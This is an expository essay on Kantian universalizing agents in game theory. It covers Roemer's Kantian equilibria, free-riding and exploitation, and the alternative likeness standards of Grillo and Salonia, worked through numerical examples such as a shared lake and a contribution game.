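# How agents that universalize fare among free-riders and agents that reason differently

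## Universalizing agents, free-riders and exploitation

A universalizing agent chooses the action that it would want every agent in its position to choose. Economists call such an agent Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will as universal law, but they don't claim to represent Kant's own view. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, places the economists' version closer to rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by what happens if everyone follows them. A group made up entirely of universalizing agents can avoid the bad outcomes of some well-known social dilemmas, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. But if some members choose differently, they can profit from the universalizers' restraint without matching it.

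Fishers on a shared lake are a common illustration. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* (Curry and Roemer, 2012) describes a community that owns a lake together. Each fisher's catch is proportional to her labor, and every extra hour of fishing makes everybody's hours less productive. As an invented example, suppose that two fishers use the lake, that neither minds the work, and that each catches 12 − H fish per hour, where H is the total number of hours they fish. If both fish for 4 hours, each catches 16 fish. If both fish for 3 hours, each catches 18. But if one fishes for 4 hours and the other for 3, the first catches 20 and the second catches 15.

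When the two fishers can choose only 3 or 4 hours, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Each player either cooperates (3 hours) or defects (4 hours). Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: R is the reward to each when both cooperate, P the punishment to each when both defect, T the temptation payoff to a lone defector, and S the "sucker" payoff to a lone cooperator. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S, which the fishers' payoffs satisfy, since 20 > 18 > 16 > 15.

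A Nash player picks the action that is best for itself, taking the actions of others as fixed. It defects against a cooperator because T is greater than R, and against a defector because P is greater than S. A universalizing agent compares only R with P, the payoffs when both players do the same thing, and cooperates because R is greater.

None of this requires altruism. The economist John Roemer, who has done much of the work on this theory, stresses this in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (2017) with the example of two people who build a house together because neither can get decent shelter alone. Neither needs to care that the other will also have a roof. The universalizing fisher likewise wants fish for herself. She differs from the Nash player in the alternatives she compares.

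Universalizing does not always lead to full cooperation, either. If players may randomize, a universalizing agent chooses the probability of cooperating that it would want both players to use. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, shows that, in the notation above, this probability is 1 only if T + S is at most 2R. If T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the players get a total of 7 when only one cooperates and 6 when both do. Two universalizers would therefore each cooperate with probability 5/6 and expect about 3.08 each, instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

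### A contribution game

A contribution game has simpler arithmetic than the lake example and works for groups of any size. Each of n agents chooses an amount x to put into a common project, then earns the sum of everyone's contributions minus x²/2, the cost of its own contribution. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) analyzes a more general form of the two-agent version.

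A Nash player considers what happens if it alone gives one more unit. That brings it a benefit of 1 at a marginal cost of x, so it stops at x = 1, whatever the others give. A universalizing agent considers what happens if everybody gives one more unit. That brings it a benefit of n at the same marginal cost, so it stops at x = n. Groups made up entirely of one type then fare as follows.

| Group size | Each Nash player gives | and earns | Each universalizer gives | and earns |
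|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 50 |
| n | 1 | n − ½ | n | n²/2 |

Each member gains (n − 1)²/2 when the whole group universalizes, so the benefit grows quickly with group size, but so does a universalizer's potential loss. In a group of ten, a universalizer's contribution costs it 50 and returns only 10 to it, so it relies on the other nine to cover the rest. A Nash player's cost never exceeds one half.

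If each agent in the two-agent version may give only 1 or 2, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1.5 and S = 1.

### Simple and multiplicative Kantian equilibrium

The idea entered economics with Laffont (1975), in *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics*. Long (2016) recounts in *The Impacts of Other-Regarding Preferences and Ethical Choice on Environmental Outcomes* that Laffont wondered why people in some countries do not leave their beer cans on the beach. A single can does almost no harm to the person who drops it, and walking to the bin is tiresome. Laffont answered that people consider what would happen if everybody dropped one.

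Roemer turned the idea into a family of equilibrium concepts. While working on a question about socialism, he and Joaquim Silvestre had looked for allocations that are efficient and also divide output in proportion to labor. He later noticed that these allocations are stable when people reason in the Kantian way. By his own account, he did not think of the simplest version of the concept for another twenty years. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) traces that version's mathematical definition to three separate lines of research: Kantian optimization, superrationality (the view that equally rational players will choose alike) and team reasoning (in which players ask what "we" should do).

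The simplest version applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and the same payoff function. A *simple Kantian equilibrium* is the common action that each player would most like everyone to take. If V(e; e, …, e) is a player's payoff when every player chooses e, the simple Kantian equilibrium is the e that maximizes this payoff. It is 3 hours in the lake example and a contribution of n in the contribution game.

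If the fishers differ in skill or in how much they like fish, they will disagree about how long everyone should fish, and a simple Kantian equilibrium will generally not exist. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, handles such cases by having players consider proportional changes to their current actions. A fisher considering staying out 5% longer asks whether she would like everyone to stay out 5% longer. A *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium* is a set of actions, possibly different for each player, such that no player would want everyone's action scaled up or down by the same factor. In symbols, for actions e₁, …, eₙ, every player's payoff from (re₁, …, reₙ) is highest at r = 1.

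In the contribution game the two concepts almost coincide. Let X be the total contribution. Scaling everyone's contribution by r gives an agent who contributes x a payoff of rX − r²x²/2. For positive contributions, this peaks at r = 1 exactly when x² = X. Since X is the same for everyone, all must contribute the same x. Then X = nx, so x² = nx and x = n. The one other solution is for everyone to give zero, which passes the multiplicative test because scaling zero changes nothing, but leaves everyone with a payoff of zero. Roemer therefore requires positive actions when he claims efficiency for the lake.

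An outcome is efficient, here meaning Pareto efficient, if no other available outcome makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Roemer's central result for symmetric games is that the simple Kantian equilibrium is efficient whenever each player's payoff always rises with the actions of the others, as with contributions to a public good, or always falls with them, as with fishing.

To prove this, suppose every fisher works the simple Kantian number of hours, e*, and that a different set of hours would help at least one fisher and hurt none.

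- If the proposal gives everyone equal hours, it contradicts the choice of e* as the best common number.
- If the hours differ, consider a fisher with the fewest, say m. By assumption she does at least as well under the proposal as she did when everyone worked e*. Now cut all the others down to m hours as well. Her payoff goes up, because less fishing by others always helps her. She therefore prefers everyone at m to everyone at e*, which again contradicts the choice of e*.

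For contributions, the same argument works with the largest contributor, raising everyone else to that level.

The argument above compares only outcomes in which each fisher keeps her own catch. Roemer proves a stronger result for the lake: even with redistribution, no other outcome would be better for everyone. When a fisher picks the hours she would want everyone to work, she ends up weighing her last hour against what it adds to the *total* catch, which is the condition for efficiency in the whole economy. A Nash fisher puts some weight on the average catch per hour, which is higher, so she fishes too long.

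When payoffs do not always rise or always fall with others' actions, a simple Kantian equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than another choice of strategies would. In the battle of the sexes, a couple must choose between two events and each prefers a different one. One partner's willingness to compromise does not always help the other, since both may give way at once. Roemer (2015) finds a version in which the simple Kantian equilibrium gives each partner an expected payoff of 0.44, while another pair of strategies would give them 0.45 and 0.60.

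### Relative and absolute exploitation

A free-rider is an agent that benefits from others' contributions while contributing less than it would want everyone to. When universalizers meet free-riders, "exploitation" can mean two things, which people often confuse.

*Relative exploitation* occurs when universalizers earn less than the free-riders they meet. *Absolute exploitation* occurs when universalizers earn less than they would if everyone, including them, were a Nash player. A lone cooperator in a two-person prisoner's dilemma suffers both, since her payoff S is below both the defector's payoff T and the mutual-defection payoff P. The fisher who stops at 3 hours takes home 15 fish while her neighbor takes 20, and she would have had 16 if both had been Nash players.

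In larger groups, relative exploitation can occur without absolute exploitation. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, extended the prisoner's dilemma to many people and defined k as the size of the smallest group of cooperators who do better than they would if everybody defected. Suppose ten neighbors can each pay 1 toward a project, and every payment returns 0.4 to each of the ten. Nobody gains by paying alone. Two payers end up at −0.2 each, worse than the zero they would get if no one paid. Three payers end up at +0.2 each, so k is 3, while the seven who pay nothing get 1.2 each. With three to nine payers, the payers are therefore exploited relatively but not absolutely. Schelling describes such cooperators as resentful of the free-riders but still better off for having joined.

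Whether a group can reach k depends on the situation, as Schelling's examples show. A lighthouse needs only enough contributors to spread the cost thinly, no matter how many others use the light. In whaling, the number of ships outside the agreement matters. If enough of them hunt without limit, whalers who limit their catch will not gain from their restraint, however many of them there are.

If people copy whoever earns more, relative exploitation threatens the universalizers even when they earn well above the all-Nash payoff. Absolute exploitation bears on whether universalizing was worthwhile at all. A universalizer who suffers only relative exploitation may resent the free-riders, but has no reason to wish that the whole group had been Nash players.

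The absolute measure needs some care when agents differ, because a payoff below the Nash level does not by itself prove that a free-rider caused it. In a symmetric game, a group of universalizers can never do worse than at a Nash equilibrium in which everyone acts alike, because that outcome is among the ones they compared. Grillo shows that this guarantee fails in asymmetric games. Two agents with incomes of 1 and 3 contribute to a public good, and each one's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the income it keeps. At the Nash equilibrium, the poorer agent gives nothing and earns 1.5, while the richer gives 1.5 and earns 2.25. At the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, both give half their income, and the payoffs are 1 and 3. The poorer agent does worse than at the Nash equilibrium, although nobody is free-riding. Grillo considers this a serious defect, arguing that cooperation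 should benefit everyone who takes part. One could reply that the poorer agent's 1.5 came from free-riding on the richer agent.

### Three kinds of partner

A universalizer can lose out to very different kinds of partners. One is the *deliberate free-rider*, who knows that others are contributing on principle and counts on it. Such a free-rider has reason to find universalizers and to pass for one.

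Other agents *reason differently without ill intent*. The Nash player in the contribution game gives 1 whether its partner gives 1, 2 or nothing, so it does not need to know that it has met a universalizer. It still fits the definition of a free-rider, because it would like everyone to give n, and it leaves its partner exactly as badly off as a deliberate free-rider who gives 1. But it does not plan to take advantage of anyone. Roemer similarly attributes incomplete recycling to some people not thinking in the Kantian way. He does not regard them as irrational, and holds that Nash play is the rational choice in a game that people truly play only once, with no past experience or shared culture to give them grounds for trust. The difference in intent does not change the payoffs, but it seems likely to affect which remedies work. An honest Nash player will fake a signal of good faith only if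 doing so benefits it and the idea occurs to it, whereas a deliberate free-rider looks for the opportunity.

The remaining case is an agent that *universalizes by another standard*. Laffont noted that what counts as "the same action" depends on the model, and when agents differ, several standards may be reasonable. In Grillo's example, one standard is that everyone gives the same fraction of their income. Grillo instead proposes treating contributions as alike when they give everyone an equal gain over the Nash outcome. By that standard, the poorer agent should give 0.1875 and the richer 1.8125, which results in payoffs of 1.625 and 2.375.

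If the poorer agent follows the equal-gain standard while the richer follows the equal-fraction standard, they contribute 0.1875 and 1.5 and earn about 1.37 and 2.53, respectively. Each earns less than it would if both followed its standard. Despite its small contribution, the poorer agent also earns less than the 1.5 it would have had at the Nash equilibrium.

Even agents who agree on the multiplicative test can disagree in this way, because the result depends on the minimum actions from which they measure contributions. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that a suitable choice of minimum actions can turn any interior Pareto-efficient outcome into a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Two sincere universalizers with different minimums in mind may therefore aim at different efficient outcomes, and each may take the other for a free-rider. For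 example, someone who believes in equal fractions would think that the poorer agent in Grillo's example owed half its income but contributed less than a fifth.

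## Why Kantian equilibrium assumes that everyone reasons alike

The universalizing fisher goes home after 3 hours because she would rather catch 18 fish than 16. But she catches 18 only if her neighbor goes home after 3 hours as well. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. I compare only outcomes in which all of us act alike.
2. The others make the same comparison.
3. They count the same actions as alike.
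4. So the outcome I choose is the one that occurs.

She can take the first step whatever anyone else does. The next two steps are claims about other people, and if either is false, the conclusion is usually false too.

Roemer's efficiency proof assumes that everyone works the simple Kantian number of hours, e*, and doesn't depend on how they came to do so. They will all work e* hours if they all universalize and all think of equal hours as the same action. If one of them doesn't, everyone working e* hours would still be efficient, but they would no longer reach that outcome.

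A single Nash player makes the universalizer's comparison false as a prediction. Suppose that two agents in the contribution game can each give 1 or 2. The universalizer gives 2, because each agent earns 2 if both give 2 and only 1.5 if both give 1. But her Nash partner gives 1 whatever she does. She therefore earns 1 by giving 2, half a unit less than the 1.5 she would have earned by giving 1, although she expected to earn half a unit more.

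The outcome is also inefficient, because both agents could earn more. If the universalizer gave 2.1 and the Nash player 1.2, they would earn about 1.10 and 2.58 instead of 1 and 2.5. In larger groups, the universalizers' false prediction may do them less harm. When one member of a group of ten is a Nash player, each universalizer expects 50 and gets 41, which is still far more than the 9.5 that each of ten Nash players would earn.

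Universalizers can fail to coordinate even when they agree on what counts as acting alike, because their best options may tie. Two drivers who meet on a road without rules would be equally happy if both kept left or both kept right, and universalizing doesn't determine which side to pick. Grillo formalizes the fourth step as a condition he calls consistency. It requires that the agents' chosen actions count as alike and that the outcome each agent imagined is the one that occurs, so drivers who break the tie differently fail it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, lists a high price of miscoordination among the problems with Kantian equilibria.

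### Solidarity and trust

Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, names two conditions under which it is natural to ask what one would like everyone to do. The first is solidarity, by which he means that people share a situation and want the same things, not that they have a particular feeling. He formalizes this as a symmetric game. The second is trust, meaning that I can count on the others to take the action I would like all of us to take. Solidarity makes it likely that people who universalize will settle on the same action, while trust concerns whether they universalize at all. Because trust has to grow out of past dealings or a common culture, he does not recommend universalizing in truly one-shot games.

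A skeptic could reply that people with a shared past usually expect a shared future, and may cooperate only because they fear punishment or want to keep their partners. Roemer accepts that some people think this way, but points out that many households recycle even though nobody can see whether they do. He believes most of them do so because they think it is right. Punishment during a strike may likewise be needed only to stop a few Nash players from crossing the picket line, and need not be why the other workers stay out. He adds that some people cooperate only once they see enough others doing so.

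Trust seems to support this defense less than Roemer suggests. Suppose that an agent in the contribution game is certain that her partner will give 2. If she also gives 2, she earns 2, but if she gives 1, she earns 2.5. Her trust means she need not fear exploitation, but it gives her no self-interested reason to cooperate. To have such a reason, she would have to believe that her partner's choice will match hers *whichever way she chooses*. If she puts the probability of a match at q, she expects 1 + q from giving 2 and 2.5 − q from giving 1, so cooperating is better when q is above three quarters. She might reasonably believe this of somebody who thinks very much as she does, but it is plainly false of a Nash player, who gives 1 either way.

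In her review of Roemer's 2019 book on the theory, *How We Cooperate*, Gold (2020) suggests a way to build the trust condition into the reasoning. She compares Kantian optimization with team reasoning, in which a player asks which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part. Kantian optimization might be the special case of team reasoning in which players consider only outcomes where all act alike, and it is common knowledge that they all reason this way (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on). An agent who universalized only under that condition could still lose to an impostor, but not to someone she knew to be a Nash player.

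### A forecast or a moral standard

The trouble with trust arises because the first step, asking "What if we all did this?", is ambiguous. The question could express a forecast that if I do this, the others will too, or a moral standard that I should do what would be best if everyone did it, whether or not they will.

In superrationality, equally rational players expect to arrive at the same answer. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* contrasts this with Roemer's idea, in which agents often ignore what the other players might do. Roemer has leaned both ways. His trust condition would be hard to explain if expectations about others did not matter, but the recyclers in his example do what they think is right.

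The *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics* held a symposium on *How We Cooperate* in 2020. Two of the titles reflect a split between rationality and morality: Peter Vallentyne's "Roemer on the Rationality of Cooperation" and Itai Sher's "Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium". In his reply, *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020) admitted that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimization is a rational approach in some situations or a moral one. Gold likewise finds that the theory sometimes describes what people do and sometimes prescribes what they should do.

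Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argued in the symposium that Roemer's theory prescribes an *action* in a game, whereas Kant's categorical imperative applies to *maxims*, the principles on which people act. Roemer presumes that they are right. The difference matters for exploitation because the action "fish for 3 hours" leaves no room for exceptions, while a maxim can include conditions, such as how the neighbors behave.

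If the comparison is a forecast, exploitation is evidence that the forecast was wrong. A fisher who stops at 3 hours and sees her neighbor carry on is ignoring that evidence if she makes the same forecast next week. The forecast may still be reasonable elsewhere, since some groups may consist of people who do reason alike. But someone who universalizes because she expects others to reason as she does should stop once she has good evidence of Nash players around her, at least in small groups.

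Exploitation does not refute a moral standard in the same way. The fisher may know that her neighbor will stay out for 4 hours and still think that 3 is right. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, gives an example in which such an agent knowingly takes a loss. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left or if one chooses middle and the other right, and 0 otherwise. A universalizer always chooses left, because it is the only action that gives the players a positive payoff when both choose it.

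Suppose she thinks the other player is equally likely to choose left or middle. She goes left, which gives her an even chance of 1, rather than middle, which would give her nothing. Now suppose she thinks the other player is equally likely to choose middle or right. She still goes left, although this gives her nothing for certain and either alternative would give her an even chance of 1. No ranking of the monetary results can explain both choices, because she chooses the gamble over a certain zero in the first case and does the reverse in the second. Her beliefs are ordinary and she isn't confused about what will happen, but she also cares about something else.

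### Salonia's axioms

Salonia's main result states exactly which patterns of choice reveal a universalizer. Standard theory assumes *independence*: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery between A and any option C to the same lottery with B in place of A. Universalizers can violate this rule. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a universalizer values each choice by what she would get if both players made it, so she prefers cooperating for certain (worth 3) to defecting for certain (worth 1). By independence, she should then also prefer certain cooperation to a lottery in which she cooperates with probability 5/6 and defects otherwise. But she prefers the lottery, which is worth about 3.08 and is her best choice.

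Salonia therefore weakens independence and proposes five axioms for an agent's ranking of actions, including randomized ones:

- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.
- The agent is not indifferent among all actions.
- Independence holds among actions that have the same universalized counterpart, meaning that the agent pairs them with the same action by the other player.
- If two actions lead to the same results whatever the other player does, the agent ranks them by what would happen if the other player acted equivalently.
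- Independence also holds among actions whose results do not depend on the other player at all.

Leaving aside technical conditions, he proves that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximizes a weighted average of the payoff it expects given its beliefs about the other player, with weight 1 − κ, and the payoff it would get if the other player acted equivalently, with weight κ. The agent in the left-middle-right example has κ = 1. The agent's beliefs about the other player do not depend on its own choice, and for Salonia this separates universalizing from magical thinking, in which a person believes that choosing an action makes others more likely to choose it.

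Roemer maintains that universalizers have ordinary self-interested preferences and differ from other agents only in how they optimize. Salonia replies that no observation could distinguish an unusual way of optimizing from an unusual preference. He also proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium between two agents who care only about the universalized outcome.

This distinction changes what exploitation means. If the fisher only wants fish, as Roemer assumes, then taking home 15 when she could have had 16 is a loss by her own standard. If she prefers the action itself, as Salonia assumes, she got what she preferred, and the number of fish is a poor measure of her welfare. Salonia adds that money could not always compensate her for having to act otherwise.

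Salonia's version accounts for the left-middle-right game, but it conflicts with Roemer's project. Roemer thinks that many cooperators act out of morality, but he models that morality as a way of optimizing and leaves their preferences self-interested. He criticizes behavioral economists for explaining cooperation by putting unusual motives into people's preferences, and on Salonia's account his own theory does much the same. Under either account, material losses can still determine which kind of agent other people imitate, even if the loser accepts those losses.

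### What counts as acting alike

Agents who all universalize must also agree on a measure of likeness, and the choice of measure matters. Sher objected in the symposium that the multiplicative test gives different results when one measures the same actions on a different scale, so the theory needs a morally privileged scale. Sloev and Lianos (2026) report in *Strategy Rescaling and the Stability of Kantian Optimization* that Roemer defended this as inherent to cooperation, because the right scale reveals the symmetry that people need to act together.

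In the contribution game, the universalizer's choice depends on the scale she uses to measure contributions. If she uses plain units, she asks whether she would like everyone to give, for example, 10% more. When her partner gives x, she passes this test by giving ½(1 + √(1 + 4x)). If she uses a logarithmic scale, scaling up everyone's action adds the same amount to each contribution, and she passes only by giving 2, whatever her partner gives.

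Two universalizers both give 2, whichever of the two scales each of them uses. Sloev and Lianos prove more generally that, in symmetric games of this kind, the efficient outcome remains an equilibrium on every scale that preserves the order of the actions. Against a Nash player, however, the scale matters. The universalizer gives about 1.62 and earns 1.31 on the plain scale, but gives 2 and earns 1 on the logarithmic scale. Universalizers who are alike and meet only each other can therefore disagree about the scale without noticing.

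Gold says that a Kantian equilibrium is an equilibrium "under a description", and cites an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two people are talking on the phone when the line goes dead. If their options are "call back" and "wait", doing the same thing is useless, since both will get a busy signal or neither will call. If their options are "call back if and only if you made the original call" and "call back if and only if you didn't", exactly one of them will call when both choose the same option. Lewis concluded that coordination is not a matter of doing whatever the others do, because some of the descriptions that make this true are contrived. Roemer instead redescribes games until they are symmetric. Gold argues that with enough freedom in the description, one could explain almost any behavior after the fact, which is Roemer's own complaint about behavioral economics.

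Even a Kantian rule that everyone shares can be the wrong one. Gold notes that when people produce something together, their rule has to match the way they divide the output. In an invented example, two members of a cooperative split their output equally. Each hour of work produces 1 unit, and x hours cost the first worker x²/2 and the second x²/4. If they consider adding the same amount of time to both their hours, they settle on 1 and 2 hours, and the cooperative earns 1.5 after costs, the most it can. If they consider changing their hours by the same percentage, they settle on about 1.21 and 1.71 hours and earn 1.46. Both workers would be better off with an equal share of the 1.5. In an economy that pays people in proportion to their work, the percentage rule is the efficient one.

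According to Gold, Roemer gives three replies: societies may differ in whether they find the efficient rule, evolution may favor those that do, and the theory is mainly a set of instructions for groups that want to cooperate. She finds the last reply somewhat disingenuous, since Roemer also uses survey data on recycling and voting to support the theory as an account of how people think. But that reply fits the reading of universalizing as a standard, because a group designing its own rules can choose a suitable measure and announce it, while strangers have to guess each other's measure.

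### How an agent can lose with no free-rider present

Even complete agreement on a measure may not be enough, as Grillo's example of two agents with incomes of 1 and 3 shows. Each agent's payoff is the total contribution, Z, times the income it keeps, so a self-interested agent contributes until the income it keeps has fallen to Z. Only the richer agent contributes at the Nash equilibrium, because its contribution of 1.5 already exceeds the poorer agent's whole income.

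The two payoffs always add up to Z(4 − Z), which is highest at Z = 2. Any outcome with a total contribution of 2 is therefore efficient, and the payoffs then add up to 4 instead of the 3.75 at the Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both agents treat equal fractions of income as the same action. If each gives the fraction α, the total is 4α, the poorer agent's payoff is 4α(1 − α), and the richer agent's is three times as much. Both payoffs are highest at α = ½, so the agents agree, and the total is 2. All four steps of the Kantian argument hold. Both agents universalize, use the same measure, and get exactly the outcome they imagined. But the poorer agent ends up worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, because it has given up half its income to raise the public good only from 1.5 to 2.

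Grillo finds the same contributions in the Lindahl equilibrium, so the result is not specific to Roemer's method. In this classic scheme, each person pays a personal price for the public good. Here the prices are a quarter and three quarters of its cost. Economists had used the scheme in earlier work on universalizing.

Equal amounts are an even less suitable measure than equal fractions. The poorer agent would like both to give 0.5, and the richer would like both to give 1.5. If each gives the amount it prefers, the contributions are the same as before, and the outcome is efficient by luck. The poorer agent expected a payoff of 0.5 and gets 1, while the richer expected 4.5 and gets 3.

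### Grillo's remedy

Grillo proposes comparing the outcomes of actions instead of the actions themselves. He uses the term *likeness relation* for any rule that specifies which combinations of actions are alike. Under his equal-gain relation, a universalizer asks which action it would take if the others responded so that everyone gained equally over the Nash equilibrium.

On a graph of the two agents' payoffs, the outcomes that count as alike lie on a straight line that starts at the Nash payoffs and rises equally for both agents. Moving up the line helps both, so both want the highest point they can reach. In the example, they have 0.25 to share, so each gains 0.125. Grillo proves that the result is never worse for anyone than the Nash equilibrium, and that it is efficient if the set of possible payoffs has a suitable shape.

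Some contributions have no counterpart under this relation, and others have two. If the richer agent contributes 1, no contribution by the poorer agent would make their gains equal. If the poorer agent contributes 0.1875, the richer agent could match its gain by giving 1.8125 or by giving 0.1875, in which case both would lose the same amount. Grillo has the agents imagine the better counterpart. They agree on which one is better because each counterpart gives both agents the same gain or loss.

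The gains need not be equal. If the agents have agreed on an efficient target that improves on the Nash equilibrium for everyone, they can treat actions as alike when these take each agent the same fraction of the way to its target payoff. Each agent will then want everyone to go all the way to the target. Universalizers can reach *any* efficient and mutually beneficial outcome this way, but as Grillo acknowledges, they must already have coordinated on the target. Most of the difficulty of reasoning alike then lies in agreeing on that target.

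Equal gains also require a common unit for the payoffs of different people. If we measure the richer agent's payoffs in units half as large, its numbers double but nothing real changes. Yet under the equal-gain rule, the poorer agent now gives about 0.167 instead of 0.1875, and in the old units the payoffs become 1.667 and 2.333. The version with a target avoids this problem because a change of units affects an agent's gain and its target gain in the same proportion. As long as the agents pick the target without comparing payoffs between people, this version needs only *cardinal* payoffs, for which the relative size of one agent's own gains is meaningful. A rule based only on how each agent ranks the outcomes would be hard to find. Grillo links this to a 1969 proof by Lloyd Shapley that no reasonable bargaining solution for two agents can rest on rankings alone.

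Another objection is that the poorer agent owes its favorable terms to its free-riding at the Nash equilibrium. Grillo partly allows for this, saying that the appeal of an equal division depends on whether this uncooperative outcome is a fair benchmark. It may be fair when the poorer agent can't afford to contribute more, but it would be harder to defend if the agent had made itself the worse contributor to improve its bargaining position.

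### Equal sacrifice

Salonia offers an alternative that measures sacrifices from each agent's best outcome instead of from the Nash equilibrium. Each agent starts from the combination of actions it likes most and works out how much payoff it would give up by acting less selfishly while the other's action stayed the same. Actions are alike if they involve equal sacrifices. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player would most like to defect against a cooperator and get 3. Cooperating instead means a sacrifice of 1, so a player who considers cooperating imagines that the other cooperates too. Salonia shows that in symmetric games, any action a pure universalizer chooses by this rule is one it could also choose by the simple Kantian rule.

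The rule can work badly elsewhere. In a battle of the sexes, suppose the partners get 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go to different events. With equal sacrifices, each partner goes to its favorite event half the time and can expect 0.75. (Salonia gives 1.5, but the example's payoffs imply 0.75.) Going to either event together would have given each at least 1. Grillo attributes such failures to how the agents calculate their sacrifices. Each holds the other's action fixed, so once both act, the sacrifices may be unequal or the outcome inefficient.

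The rule does reasonably well in Grillo's own example, however. The poorer agent's best outcome is to give nothing while the richer agent gives all of its 3, for a payoff of 3. The richer agent's best outcome is to give 1 while the poorer agent gives its whole income of 1, for a payoff of 4. Measured from these best payoffs, contributions of 0.25 by the poorer agent and 1.75 by the richer are equal sacrifices, and both agents prefer this pair to every other pair that the rule treats as equal sacrifices. The outcome is efficient, but the richer agent takes the whole gain over the Nash equilibrium, and the poorer agent does exactly as well as it did there.

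| What the agents count as alike | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Poorer earns | Richer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Nash equilibrium) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Equal fractions of income | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal gains | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |
| Equal sacrifices | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Equal sacrifice, like equal gains, requires comparing people's payoffs. Salonia replies that every form of universalizing compares people in some way. Roemer's version compares their actions, as Sher pointed out, and symmetry merely makes the comparison easy to overlook.

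The harm from a disagreement depends on which standard each agent favors. If each follows whichever of the last two standards has it give less, the poorer agent gives 0.1875 and the richer 1.75. They earn about 1.57 and 2.42, which is less than each expected but more than at the Nash equilibrium. If each follows the standard that has it give more, they give 0.25 and 1.8125 and earn about 1.55 and 2.45, which is more than each expected.

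## What universalizers and free-riders earn when they mix

Universalizers who share a game with Nash players may lose a little or a lot, depending on how each type responds to the other. A *Kant-Nash equilibrium* is an outcome of a mixed population in which every Nash player does the best it can given what the others do, and every universalizer, or Kantian, satisfies its own universalizing test. The definition doesn't specify whose actions a Kantian imagines changing along with its own. Long (2016) named the two main possibilities in *Kant-Nash equilibrium in a quantity-setting oligopoly*. In an *inclusive* Kant-Nash equilibrium, a Kantian imagines that everybody follows suit, including Nash players. In an *exclusive* one, it imagines that only its fellow Kantians do. Inclusive Kantians are usually more exposed, because they wrongly count on Nash players to follow suit.

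### One universalizer and one Nash player

In the two-agent contribution game, giving x costs x²/2, and a Nash player always gives 1. How much a Kantian gives depends on the test it uses.

Under the simple test, the Kantian gives 2 whoever its partner is. A Nash player gives 1, so the total is 3. The Kantian then earns 3 − 2 = 1 and the Nash player earns 3 − ½ = 2.5.

Under the multiplicative test, the Kantian imagines scaling both players' actual contributions by the same factor, and is satisfied with its contribution x when x² equals the total. Its partner gives 1, so x² = x + 1 and x is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The total is about 2.618 and the Kantian's cost is about 1.309, so the Kantian earns about 1.31, while the Nash player earns about 2.12. The Kantian gives less than 2 because scaling up a partner's contribution of 1 would add less to the total than scaling up a contribution of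 2.

Either way, the Kantian suffers absolute exploitation, since two Nash players would earn 1.5 each. Giving 1 is the best reply to any partner in this game, so a Kantian who gives any other amount while its partner gives 1 must earn less than 1.5. Sloev and Lianos prove a general version for two agents who gain a constant amount from each unit and whose cost of giving each further unit rises steadily. The multiplicative Kantian always gives more than a Nash player would, but less than the efficient amount. It earns less than it would if both played Nash, and its partner earns more.

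The Nash player gains more than the Kantian loses. When the Kantian gives 2, it ends up 0.5 worse off than if both had played Nash, and the Nash player ends up 1 better off. If the Nash player transferred 0.75 to the Kantian, both would be better off than two Nash players, but the Nash player has no reason of its own to do so.

The two tests also require different knowledge. A Kantian who gives 2 to everyone doesn't need to know anything about its partner, and neither does the Nash player. The multiplicative Kantian has to observe or predict how much its partner gives, but not why. If it did know why, its reasoning would look odd, because it would be imagining a change that it knew its partner would never make. Grafton, Kompas and Long (2017), in *A brave new world?*, call such a scenario "obviously unrealistic". That description is a problem only for a Kantian who treats universalizing as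 a forecast rather than a moral standard.

### Groups of ten

Suppose m of ten agents are Kantians who each give 10, and the others are Nash players who each give 1. The total contribution is 10m + (10 − m), or 9m + 10. Each agent earns this total minus its own cost, which is 50 for a Kantian and 0.5 for a Nash player. A Kantian therefore earns 9m − 40, and a Nash player earns 9m + 9.5.

Ten Nash players would earn 9.5 each. The Kantians do better than that only if 9m is more than 49.5, which takes at least six of them, so Schelling's k is 6. With four Kantians or fewer, each earns less than zero and would have been better off without the project. In a group of n agents, the number of Kantians must exceed (n + 1)/2, which is slightly more than half the group whatever its size.

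Each Kantian earns 49.5 less than each Nash player. This gap is the same however many Kantians there are, because everyone benefits equally from the total and payoffs differ only in cost, which is 50 for a Kantian and one half for a Nash player. When a Nash player turns Kantian, the total rises by 9, which raises the payoff of each of the other nine agents by 9, whatever their type. The convert ends up 40.5 worse off. The others gain 81 between them, so the group gains overall, but any Kantian would gain 40.5 by switching back.

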